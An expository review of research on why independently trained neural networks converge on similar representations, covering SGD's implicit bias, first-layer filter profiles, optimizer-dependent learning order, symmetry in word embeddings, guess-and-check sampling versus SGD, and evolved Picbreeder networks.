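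Ziyin and colleagues tested whether the matching extends to nonlinear networks. They trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST, scrambling the second network's images with a random matrix. Every layer of one network aligned almost perfectly with every layer of the other, whether the networks were linear or used the smooth tanh nonlinearity.

It's unclear whether SGD's penalty caused this alignment. Training lasted only five passes through the data, using Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, and may have been too short for such a slow drift. Both networks also learned the same ten digit classes, which alone could have produced much of the alignment.

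A second experiment tested the mechanism more directly. Pairs of two-layer ReLU networks learned to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, and a random matrix transformed the second network's inputs. When the networks were trained using SGD without weight decay, their alignment rose as the gradient penalty fell, and it tracked the penalty more closely than it tracked the loss. Strong weight decay removed the alignment, as the theory predicts, though it may also have stopped the networks from fitting the teacher well. Changing the batch size made little difference, which is also consistent with the theory, because batch sizes smaller than the full dataset affect the strength of the penalty but not where it is smallest.

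The evidence from large models is weaker. Ziyin and colleagues found positive CKA between the layers of pretrained vision transformers of different sizes, using 300 ImageNet images. But these layers have more neurons than there were images, which inflates raw CKA. The comparison also didn't vary the optimizer. Similarity scores between real vision models and real language models are far below the perfect match in the theorem.

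### How much depends on the noise?

The proof assumes that the error left after training does not depend on the input. This is unrealistic for most tasks. A language model can predict the word after "the United States of" almost perfectly, but not the word after "I bought a". An image classifier makes larger errors on blurry photographs. Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge that the match is no longer perfect when the error depends on the input.

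If the labels contain no noise and the network fits them exactly, every example's gradient is zero and the penalty doesn't favor any of these solutions over another, so something else must make the runs alike. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case, in which a two-layer ReLU network learns a noiseless linear function that depends on only one direction of its input. With four or more neurons, the network has infinitely many exact solutions, including ones in which no neuron points along that direction, and SGD would stay at any of them if it started there.

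They proved that SGD from small enough starting weights nevertheless turns every neuron almost exactly toward the relevant direction or its opposite. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so the target function dominates the gradient and pulls each neuron toward one of these two directions. The neurons then grow until the network fits the data.

Each neuron's share of the function still depends on its starting weights. Tsikouras and colleagues predicted these shares before training, and in 20 runs at each of three widths, the predictions had a correlation of at least 0.948 with the final shares on a logarithmic scale. But the starting weights only affect how the fixed total strength of each group of neurons with the same orientation is divided within the group. This division doesn't change the similarity matrix, because all neurons in a group have the same activations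 up to scale. Two runs can therefore have nearly identical similarity matrices even though their individual neurons don't correspond one to one.

SGD's penalty also doesn't help when the training data don't determine the function itself. Suppose the labels are noisy in the earlier example with red circles and blue squares. The expected squared gradient is then proportional to u₁² + v₁² + u₂² + v₂², which is the same for every split between colour and shape when u₁ = v₁ and u₂ = v₂.

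### A theorem that doesn't need SGD

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the optimizer. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar representations to paired inputs, such as two descriptions of one scene, while a second term in the loss keeps all its representations from becoming the same. If an image network and a text network each receive inputs that preserve all the information about every state of the world, and their pairs connect the same states, then both networks are solving the same problem in different coordinates. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, their representations must match up to rotation, whatever method finds it.

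This argument depends mostly on the uniqueness condition. The condition fails if both members of every pair show the same state, the case that *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* examined. It can hold if some pairs link different but related states.

Balestriero and LeCun's experiments suggest that the training objective has a large effect in practice. A text network trained on pairs of descriptions of the same image needed 21.6 million samples to match a vision model as closely as a network trained on next-word prediction did after 900 million samples from the same corpus. However, an image-captioning model had written many of the descriptions, so the text already contained some information about images.

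Implicit bias can also make networks less alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) attributes the similarity between models to relationships between objects and their attributes. It treats the differing biases of architectures and training procedures as obscuring that similarity. This is compatible with Ziyin and Chuang's theorem, because both networks in the theorem train with the same kind of SGD.

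## How do data statistics and gradient descent act together?

In some image classifiers, it takes both the data and gradient descent to make separate runs alike. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) examined convolutional networks that were standard at the time, mainly from the VGG and ResNet families. The first layers became sensitive to the same kinds of image detail in every run, although the networks didn't need this sensitivity to perform well.

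### A shared profile in the first layer

Each filter in a convolutional network's first layer is a list of weights, and its response to an image patch is the inner product of the weights and the patch. To compare sets of filters, Chowers and Weiss computed the principal components of the training patches. These are perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, …, ordered from most to least variation among the patches. In photographs, the first components are smooth changes across the patch and the last are fine, rapidly alternating detail.

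The energy profile of K filters w₁, …, w_K is the layer's typical sensitivity to each direction:

e_i = √[ (1/K) Σ (w_k · u_i)² ]

where the sum runs over the filters. Reordering or rotating the set of filters leaves the profile unchanged. The table gives correlations between pairs of profiles for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrity faces.

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
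|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, different seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG, different first-layer widths | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG and ResNet | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG, true labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG, after training and before | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The last row rules out the starting weights as the source. Random filters are about equally sensitive to every direction, while trained filters are most sensitive to detail that is neither very coarse nor very fine.

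Networks trained on the random labels had nearly the same profile, even though they can only memorise their examples and no kind of detail should be especially useful for that. This counts against the explanation that the profile arises because it is the best one for recognising objects. It could still help with that task, since very fine detail is often noise and very smooth changes often come from the lighting.

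In a second, more decisive control, Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers. In deep VGG networks, loss and accuracy barely changed on both the training images and new ones, because the later layers compensated. Low loss therefore doesn't require the shared profile. They infer that a search that selected only for low loss, such as a genetic algorithm, would not favor the profile, though they did not run one.

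A shared profile is weaker evidence that two networks are alike than a shared similarity matrix is. Two copies of the filter (1, 1) have the same profile as the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the two copies can't distinguish the two directions. This may be why Bansal and colleagues found that early layers trained on random labels worked worse in stitched networks, even though their profiles might have looked normal.

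### How gradient descent produces the profile

Chowers and Weiss explained the profile with a linear network that averages the responses of all its filters over the whole image. Along one direction, let m be the average filter's component, λ the typical (root-mean-square) size of the patches, and b the average product of the patches and the label. With the squared loss, each step of gradient descent is, up to constants,

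m ← m + η(b − λ²m)

Starting from m = 0, this gives after t steps

m = (b/λ²) · [1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ]

The theorem assumes that the labels are uncorrelated with each direction taken singly. In a finite dataset, b is still not exactly zero, because chance leaves a small correlation. Its typical size is proportional to λ, since larger patch values produce larger chance products. Every filter receives the same gradient, so if the starting weights are tiny, the whole layer has the profile

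e_i ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)ᵗ] / λ_i

The labels have dropped out. Only the patch sizes λ_i, the step size and the number of steps remain. Take a strong direction with λ = 1, a weak one with λ = 0.1, and a step size of 0.5:

| Steps | Sensitivity to strong direction | Sensitivity to weak direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 to 1 |
| 21 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1 to 3.9 |
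| Limit | 1.0 | 10 | 1 to 10 |

Early in training, the layer is most sensitive to the directions in which the images vary most. In the limit of long training, its sensitivity is inversely proportional to λ, so every direction contributes equally to its output, which is known as whitening. Ordinary training stops after the layer has whitened the high-variance directions but before it has whitened the low-variance ones. The sensitivity then peaks at directions of intermediate variance, as it does in real networks.

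Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with real networks using the number of steps that fitted best. The correlations were 0.90 for ImageNet, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA. Choosing the number of steps this way makes a good fit easier, so their interventions are stronger evidence. When they stretched the patches along one direction, the profile changed as the formula predicted. They also relabelled CIFAR-10 images by how much energy each had along a chosen direction, which breaks the assumption about labels. The correlation between true-label and random-label profiles then fell to around zero.

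The proof has two weak points. It assumes that different patches of an image are uncorrelated, but Chowers and Weiss measured correlations above 0.5 between pixels ten apart. It also treats the size of b as close to its average because its variance shrinks as the dataset grows. But the average shrinks too, so the typical spread stays at about 76% of the average however large the dataset is. Agreement between seeds doesn't depend on this second step, because runs with the same labels share the same b. The step does matter for agreement between networks trained on true and random labels, which in real networks probably needs some averaging that the linear model leaves out.

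### Strong directions first

Gradient descent's habit of fitting strong directions first is more general. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived it for deep linear networks. They assumed whitened inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. The strength s of a direction is then the size of its correlation with the output, and a two-layer network has to learn w₁w₂ = s. For the loss ½(s − w₁w₂)², gradient flow gives

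dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)  and  dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

If the two weights start equal, their product p follows

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

While p is tiny, this is close to 2sp, so p grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s. The time it takes to grow from p₀ to p is

t = (1/2s) · ln[ p(s − p₀) / (p₀(s − p)) ]

Suppose one direction has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both products start at 0.001. The strong direction is 99% learned at time 1.6, when the weak one is only 2.4% learned. The weak one reaches 99% at time 5.8.

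For whole matrices, the directions evolve independently only if the starting weights line up with them. Saxe and colleagues found that the solution was still a good approximation for small random starting weights. A nonlinear network trained on the same task behaved similarly, though they expected this to depend on the problem.

These linear networks would end up with the same function even if they learned in a different order, provided training finished. The order matters more when several functions fit the data. In the earlier example with red circles and blue squares, colour and shape were equally strong, so each run's starting weights determined which one it relied on more. If colour instead takes the values +2 and −2 while shape still takes +1 and −1, colour's product grows by a factor of k² in the time shape's grows by a factor of k.

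If the products start at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, colour ends up supplying over 99% of the output, whichever product started larger. Both runs now give a red square an output of about 1, where before they gave 0.82 and −0.82. The data gave colour a moderate advantage, and gradient flow from small weights turned it into near-total reliance on colour.

Sign descent, the simplified version of Adam, increases all four weights at the same rate. From the same starting points, both products end near 1/3, so colour supplies two thirds of the output and the output for the red square is about 0.33. Different runs of sign descent also learn the same function, though it differs from the one gradient descent learns.

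### Do real networks share a learning order?

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tracked which images each copy classified correctly during training. At any given stage, nearly all the copies tended to get the same images right and the same images wrong. The researchers also scored each image by how early and how consistently the copies learned it. These scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much less accurate AlexNet.

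The common order disappeared when the labels were random and when the networks had to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of random points. SGD and the architecture therefore don't impose a common order on every dataset.

Different kinds of learner can learn the same data in different orders. AdaBoost builds a classifier by adding simple rules one at a time, each concentrating on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. On CIFAR-10, its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of neural networks. But AdaBoost differs from a neural network in its architecture as well as its learning rule, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent. Hacohen and colleagues also found that neural networks shared a common learning order with several optimizers, so that order doesn't depend on the details of SGD.

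Random labels destroyed this order but left the first-layer profile almost unchanged. The profile depends mainly on the images, while the order in which a network learns to classify them also depends on how the labels relate to the images.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) studied what networks learn first by editing photographs of one class so that their average pixel values, and the correlations between pixels, matched those of another class. A fully trained classifier should mostly ignore such an edit. Early in training, however, networks often assigned the edited images to the other class. One architecture did so for over 40% of them after about a thousand steps. Later in training, the networks relied on more complex patterns.

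Language models learned in a similar sequence. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia models on artificial text with realistic frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words), and on artificial text that also had realistic frequencies of token pairs. Loss on the first kind of text reached its early low point before loss on the second. Changing the seed had very little effect on the loss curves.

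Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) later extended the comparison to other kinds of language model in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with three architectures, two training datasets and 14 million to 12 billion parameters. During training, all the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of progressively longer word sequences. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level behaviour: a word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context.

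*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied only the order of the training text between runs. The models passed through the same five phases but spent different amounts of time in each. The evidence that the phases are shared is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers fitted one statistical model of the phases to all the runs together, which makes shared phases more likely to appear.

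None of these language-model comparisons isolates the optimizer. Stronger patterns might come first under any method that improves a network gradually.

### Does Muon change the order?

Muon provides a test, because it gives every direction of a weight matrix a step of the same size. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, solved the training of linear networks under a simplified Muon with no momentum. In a two-layer network with whitened inputs, both layers' weights grow at the same constant speed in every direction, so learning a direction of strength s takes a time proportional to √s. The weak direction finishes first:

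| Optimizer | First direction to finish | Progress of the other direction by then |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | Strong (s = 4) | 2.4% |
| Simplified Muon | Weak (s = 1) | 25% |

The data and the architecture are the same in both rows, so the change of optimizer alone reverses the order. Adding layers brings simplified Muon's finishing times closer together. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) proves a related result for a simple model that stores facts. Muon learns common and rare facts almost equally well, while gradient descent falls further behind on the rare ones as the data become more unbalanced.

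Vasudeva and colleagues also tested real networks. In one dataset, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. After training, the researchers froze the representation and retrained only the final layer on balanced data to test how much information about the photographs the representation contained. SGD's representations did much worse on the hardest group of images than Muon's and Adam's.

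That experiment shows that the optimizer can change what a representation contains, but it doesn't show that Muon's equal steps are the reason. Adam doesn't take equal steps, yet it eventually did about as well as Muon. Adam also did better than Muon on a language task with a similar misleading cue.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with one added bright pixel whose position identified the digit as reliably as its shape did. When they later moved the pixel to a position that indicated a different digit, networks trained with SGD followed the digit's shape more often, while networks trained with Muon followed the pixel more often.

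The preference also depended on the data. With a dim pixel, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on images that contained only the digit, but with a bright enough pixel, Muon did better. The theory would predict this if brightening the pixel made it the stronger direction.

*From Parallel to Sequential* explains why noise from small batches partly restores the usual order under Muon. Suppose the true gradients along two directions are 0.1 and 0.2. Without noise, simplified Muon takes a step of +1 along both. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each gradient often flips its sign, so the average steps shrink to about 0.08 and 0.16. The weights then move about twice as fast along the direction with the larger gradient, as they would under gradient descent. The theory uses simpler noise than real batches produce, but smaller batches yielded representations of lower effective rank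 in vision and language models.

### Why months form a circle

Sometimes a symmetry in the data predicts the shape of the shared representation. Language models tend to arrange the months of the year in a circle and historical years along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traced both shapes to how often words occur near each other.

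Their theory covers word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Embedding methods such as word2vec approximately fit a table M, whose entry for each pair of words is the logarithm of how much more often they occur near each other than chance would predict. Huh and colleagues derived the same quantity for their idealised network. In Wikipedia, the value for two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March have about the same value as June and August.

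For any table with this symmetry, the eigenvectors are waves around the year. The slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, because months close together have similar statistics, and it comes as a sine and cosine pair. The two leading coordinates of month number m are therefore proportional to

cos(2πm/12)  and  sin(2πm/12)

which trace a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve instead. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings built from Wikipedia and in the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. Language models' representations of numbers also contain waves.

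The circle doesn't depend only on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues replaced every month–month entry in the table with the value expected by chance, and the months' 1,000-dimensional embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so their statistics reflect the order of the months. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover that order.

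But the data alone don't determine the circle. These methods learn two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. With these vectors in matrices W and W′, training fits WW′ᵀ to M. A change to W′ can therefore undo any invertible matrix A applied to W, as in a two-layer linear network. With A = diag(10, 1) on the two leading coordinates, the circle becomes an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide.

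Karkada and colleagues exclude such solutions by assuming that W′ starts as a rotated copy of W and that training follows gradient flow. Gradient flow then keeps the two matrices balanced, as in linear networks, so the circle keeps its shape. Weight decay would favour the same balance. A simpler method with only one vector per word does not need this assumption about training, because the loss fixes the geometry up to rotation.

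Karkada and colleagues computed the Wikipedia embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M, using the balanced solution, so these embeddings don't test the assumption. Gemma's weights came from training, and its representations of the months form a circle, but the theory doesn't cover transformers.

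## Do networks found without gradient descent compute the same functions?

Guess and check is a gradient-free test that repeatedly draws all of a network's weights at random from the starting distribution until the network labels every training example correctly.

The first randomly drawn network that fits the training data is a random sample from all the networks that fit, weighted only by the starting distribution. If networks trained with SGD give different answers from these random networks on new inputs, or agree with one another more than the random networks do, then SGD itself affects which functions they learn.

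### Why the training set has to be tiny

If a random network fits the training examples with probability p, guess and check needs 1/p guesses on average. A network that labelled n two-class examples by coin flips would fit all of them with probability (1/2)ⁿ. Random networks can do much better than coin flips when the task is simple. But even if a network that fits the earlier examples has a 90% chance of fitting each new one, the probability of fitting all n is 0.9ⁿ, which still shrinks exponentially as n grows.

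| Training examples | Average guesses at 50% each | Average guesses at 90% each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 5 |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 29 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 38,000 |
| 600 | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ | 3 × 10²⁷ |

The bottom-right entry would take about 90 trillion years at a million guesses a second, so experimenters either use only a few dozen examples or find another way to estimate the distribution of networks that fit the training data.

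### Early evidence for the architecture

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) took the second route in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so two networks computed the same function only if they agreed on all 100. Their main task was separating odd from even MNIST digits, using 10,000 training images and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. In principle, 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different functions fit the training images.

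They trained a million networks with SGD, stopped each one as soon as it fitted the training set, and counted how often each function appeared. For the random networks, they used the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow a multivariate normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. A formula conditions this distribution on the training labels, so they didn't need to guess random weights until a network fitted the training set.

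The two sets of probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement, though often looser, for clothing photographs, film reviews and radar data, and for several optimizers, including Adam. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the network's inductive bias.

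The match is less surprising than those tiny probabilities suggest. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so one can estimate a function's probability by multiplying the error rates of individual images. SGD and random sampling will therefore give whole functions similar probabilities if their error rates on each image are similar. The agreement is still real, but it consists of about 100 matching error rates, most of them close to zero.

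Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, actually ran guess and check on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network had over 10,000 weights, enough that it could fit the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong. Yet when the researchers normalised the size of the weights and compared networks with similar training loss, the random networks that fitted the training images had about the same test accuracy as those trained with SGD.

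To explain this, they proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that generalise poorly. Small differences in shape can produce enormous differences in volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a minimum twice as wide along each of N weights has 2ᴺ times the volume.

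In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) later proved that ReLU networks have a bias of this kind. Suppose a network with 5 neurons per layer can do the task, and the actual network has 100. If 95 neurons in each layer always output zero, the other 5 can act as the small network. Of the 10,000 weights between two neighbouring layers, 9,500 then multiply zeros and can take any value. A simple solution therefore leaves most weights free, which gives it a large volume. If a network of width w and depth d can do the task, a randomly chosen network of width W and depth D that fits the n training examples has an error rate on new data of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

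### Better starting weights for SGD

Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that SGD would do much better without the matching by loss, because most guess-and-check networks have a high normalised loss. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, identified the size of the weights as a further problem. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. A network with such large weights has a very low loss as soon as it labels the training images correctly, so the gradients almost vanish and SGD effectively stops.

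Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and check didn't benefit, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which label this kind of ReLU network outputs.

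They also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already labelled every training image correctly, but SGD raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. SGD therefore keeps moving among networks that fit the training data, toward ones with larger margins.

To isolate the effects of size, Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of three architectures: LeNet, a fully connected network (MLP) and a small ResNet. Each task was to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with at most 32 training images in the main experiments. For each setting, they collected 100 networks that fit the training data from each method, and repeated this on four training subsets.

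| Change | SGD's test accuracy | Guess and check's test accuracy | Chance that a guess fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | Rises | Mostly unchanged | Roughly unchanged |
| More depth | Falls or stays level | Falls | Falls |

The benefit of width must come from SGD here, since wider random networks were no better. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, because depth hurt both methods. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, which would be hard to support with so few images. By contrast, in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), typical fitting networks became more accurate with depth on a small artificial task whose points formed spirals.

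### Does more data close the gap?

Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 training images and Peleg and Hein used 16, which could explain much of their disagreement. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, also used larger training sets than Peleg and Hein. They used a simulation method from physics to estimate how much of weight space has each level of test performance. The typical low-loss network generally did better on test data than the ones SGD found, especially when the networks were narrow.

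Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested networks of intermediate size, with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The networks sorted images of handwritten digits or clothing into ten classes. The researchers explored the weight settings with a random walk rather than by guessing. The walk avoids levels of accuracy it has already visited often, and the strength of the avoidance needed to even out the visits shows how common each level is among all weight settings. Some walks took more than three weeks.

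For most networks, SGD's lead shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. These are the results for digits in two of the three architectures:

| Network | Training images | Random fitting networks | SGD | Random networks' errors per SGD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 1.6 |
| Base | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 1.4 |
| Wider | 30 | 30.9% | 58.0% | 1.6 |
| Wider | 600 | 77.1% | 87.3% | 1.8 |

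Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The last column makes this less clear. The gap in percentage points shrinks whenever two methods both approach 100% accuracy, and in the wider network, SGD's advantage grew when measured as a ratio of errors. Most of the narrowing also happened between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six combinations of network and dataset, though these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

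### Why width and depth can pull in opposite directions

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies width and depth in matrix factorization, where one can prove how guess and check behaves. A product of weight matrices has to reproduce some measurements of a low-rank matrix, and it generalizes if it also gets the unmeasured part right.

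The earlier example with one missing entry shows the effect of width. The top row is (1, 2), the bottom-left entry is 2, and the matrix has rank 1 only if the last entry is 4. Let W = W₂W₁/√k, where k is the number of hidden neurons and every weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With k = 1, W always has rank 1, so any guess that closely matches the three known entries must have a last entry close to 4.

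Each entry of W is a sum of k independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the four entries approach independent normal variables as k grows. In that limit, matching three of them gives no information about the fourth, which is still centred on zero and falls within half a unit of 4 about once in 4,400 draws.

Alexander and colleagues proved this more generally, including for networks with nonlinear activations. As the width goes to infinity, guess and check predicts the unmeasured part no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. Gradient descent from tiny weights should still end near 4, because it tends toward low-rank solutions. In a wide network, almost all the weights that fit the data give the wrong value for the missing entry, but gradient descent from near zero doesn't sample them evenly.

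Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. For 2-by-2 matrices with independent normal entries, each added factor typically halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger one. After ten factors, the ratio is around one in a thousand, so the product almost has rank 1. A guess that matches the three known entries will then usually have a last entry near 4. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check improves with depth when the true matrix has rank 1, so a deep enough network can recover that matrix without gradient descent.

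The result depends on the target, since a bias toward rank 1 would give the wrong answer if the true matrix had rank 2. This may be why depth helped random networks in some experiments and hurt them in others. The network also has to be deep relative to its width. With 100 neurons per layer, the ratio of the two largest singular values changes by only about 0.5% per layer.

The width theorem is compatible with Madhow and Wang's proof that random fitting networks generalise. Their bound, wdWD/n, grows with the width W, so a wider network needs more data for the same guarantee. Alexander and colleagues increased the width while keeping the data fixed, which eventually makes the bound too large to be useful.

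### Same accuracy, different predictions

Most of these experiments compared accuracy, but networks with similar accuracies can still disagree on many inputs. Two classifiers with accuracies a and b must disagree on at least |a − b| of the test inputs, and if their errors never overlap, they disagree on (1 − a) + (1 − b) of them. In Peleg and Hein's rerun of the original comparison, the accuracies were 83.6% and 82.8%, so an SGD network and a random network could disagree on anywhere from 0.8% to 33.6% of the images.

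Mingard and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence because it used the predictions themselves. They also tested the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in infinitely wide, lazy networks. Its average error was 1.69%, close to SGD's 1.88%. But about a third of the SGD runs produced a set of 100 labels that never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel. Matching error rates had hidden this difference. (At such low error rates, the two methods still agree on at least 96% of individual images.)

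High accuracy forces some agreement. Two networks that are each 82.8% accurate can disagree on up to 34.4% of inputs, while two that are 96.3% accurate can disagree on at most 7.4%. So when SGD's bias raised accuracy on 0s and 7s, it also raised the minimum agreement between separately trained networks from about 66% to 93%.

The optimizer can make networks agree even where the training data don't determine the right answer. For example, the earlier network f = u₁v₁ · colour + u₂v₂ · shape sees only red circles and blue squares in training, with colour worth ±2 and shape worth ±1. If all four weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, half of the draws label the training examples correctly. Of the networks that do, about 64% classify a red square by its colour and the rest by its shape, so two of these networks picked at random agree about red squares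 only 54% of the time. Gradient flow from small enough weights produces a network that classifies red squares by colour in nearly every run, so networks trained this way nearly always agree.

Architecture and data can therefore explain most of the agreement between networks when the training set is large and the task is easy, as in Mingard and colleagues' main experiment. That experiment relied on an infinite-width approximation and only 100 test images, so it's weak evidence about harder tasks. The evidence that the optimizer matters is strongest when data are scarce and networks are wide. In that setting, SGD finds a small and unusually accurate subset of the networks that fit the training data, so the networks it finds must agree with each other more than fitting networks do in general.

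Networks can also give the same answers but respond differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared randomly sampled networks with networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The task was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Both kinds of network initially solved the test problems. After memorising new, noisy data, the sampled networks still got about 95% of the original test problems right, while the AdamW networks got only about 75%.

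## Do networks found by evolution have the same internals?

Guess and check starts over with every draw, which limits it to tiny tasks. Evolutionary algorithms don't need gradients either, but they build on earlier successes by keeping the networks that do well, making small random changes to copies of them, and repeating. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared evolved networks with networks that gradient descent had trained to produce the same outputs, and found that the internals of the two kinds looked completely different.

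### Breeding pictures

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. A small neural network drew each picture. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site mutated the parents' networks to produce the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed from. Most possible networks draw meaningless blobs, but visitors found butterflies, cars and a skull. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a record of 9,758 published images and their ancestry.

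Each network is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel draws the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Each hidden neuron also produces one number per pixel, so researchers can draw its activations as an image too.

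The neurons apply various functions, including sines and bell-shaped Gaussian curves. A Gaussian has the same value at x and −x, so a neuron that applies one to x has a left-right symmetric image. If a later neuron depends on x only through neurons with symmetric images, its image is symmetric too.

Picbreeder used an algorithm called NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), which starts with very small networks. It changes their weights at random and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection, so the networks grow during the search.

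### Training a copy

Evolved networks have irregular wiring, with many connections that skip layers. Kumar and colleagues converted them to ordinary layered networks in three steps:

1. Put each neuron in a layer after all the neurons it depends on.
2. Where a connection skips layers, add neurons that copy the value forward unchanged.
3. Give every connection that the evolved network lacks a weight of zero.

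The converted network does exactly the same computation as the original network. Kumar and colleagues needed the conversion because training on the raw evolved wiring got stuck with all three random seeds they tried. They gave the converted network's architecture random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colours of all 65,536 pixels in the skull picture. The trained network's picture looked identical to the original picture.

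Kumar and colleagues used the whole image at every training step, although they call their method "conventional SGD". Their training therefore had no batch noise, and so lacked the implicit penalty that Ziyin and Chuang's theorem relies on. The experiment can't show how that noise would have affected the internals.

### The same skull from different neurons

The skull is almost symmetric. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The converted network has only 24 distinct activation images because many of its neurons are copies. The trained network's hidden layers contain irregular, finely detailed images. Kumar and colleagues saw no clear symmetry in any of its 12 hidden layers, only in the output.

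Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The paper shows selected examples, but they released the results for every weight. They found similar contrasts for a butterfly and an apple. For example, one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side.

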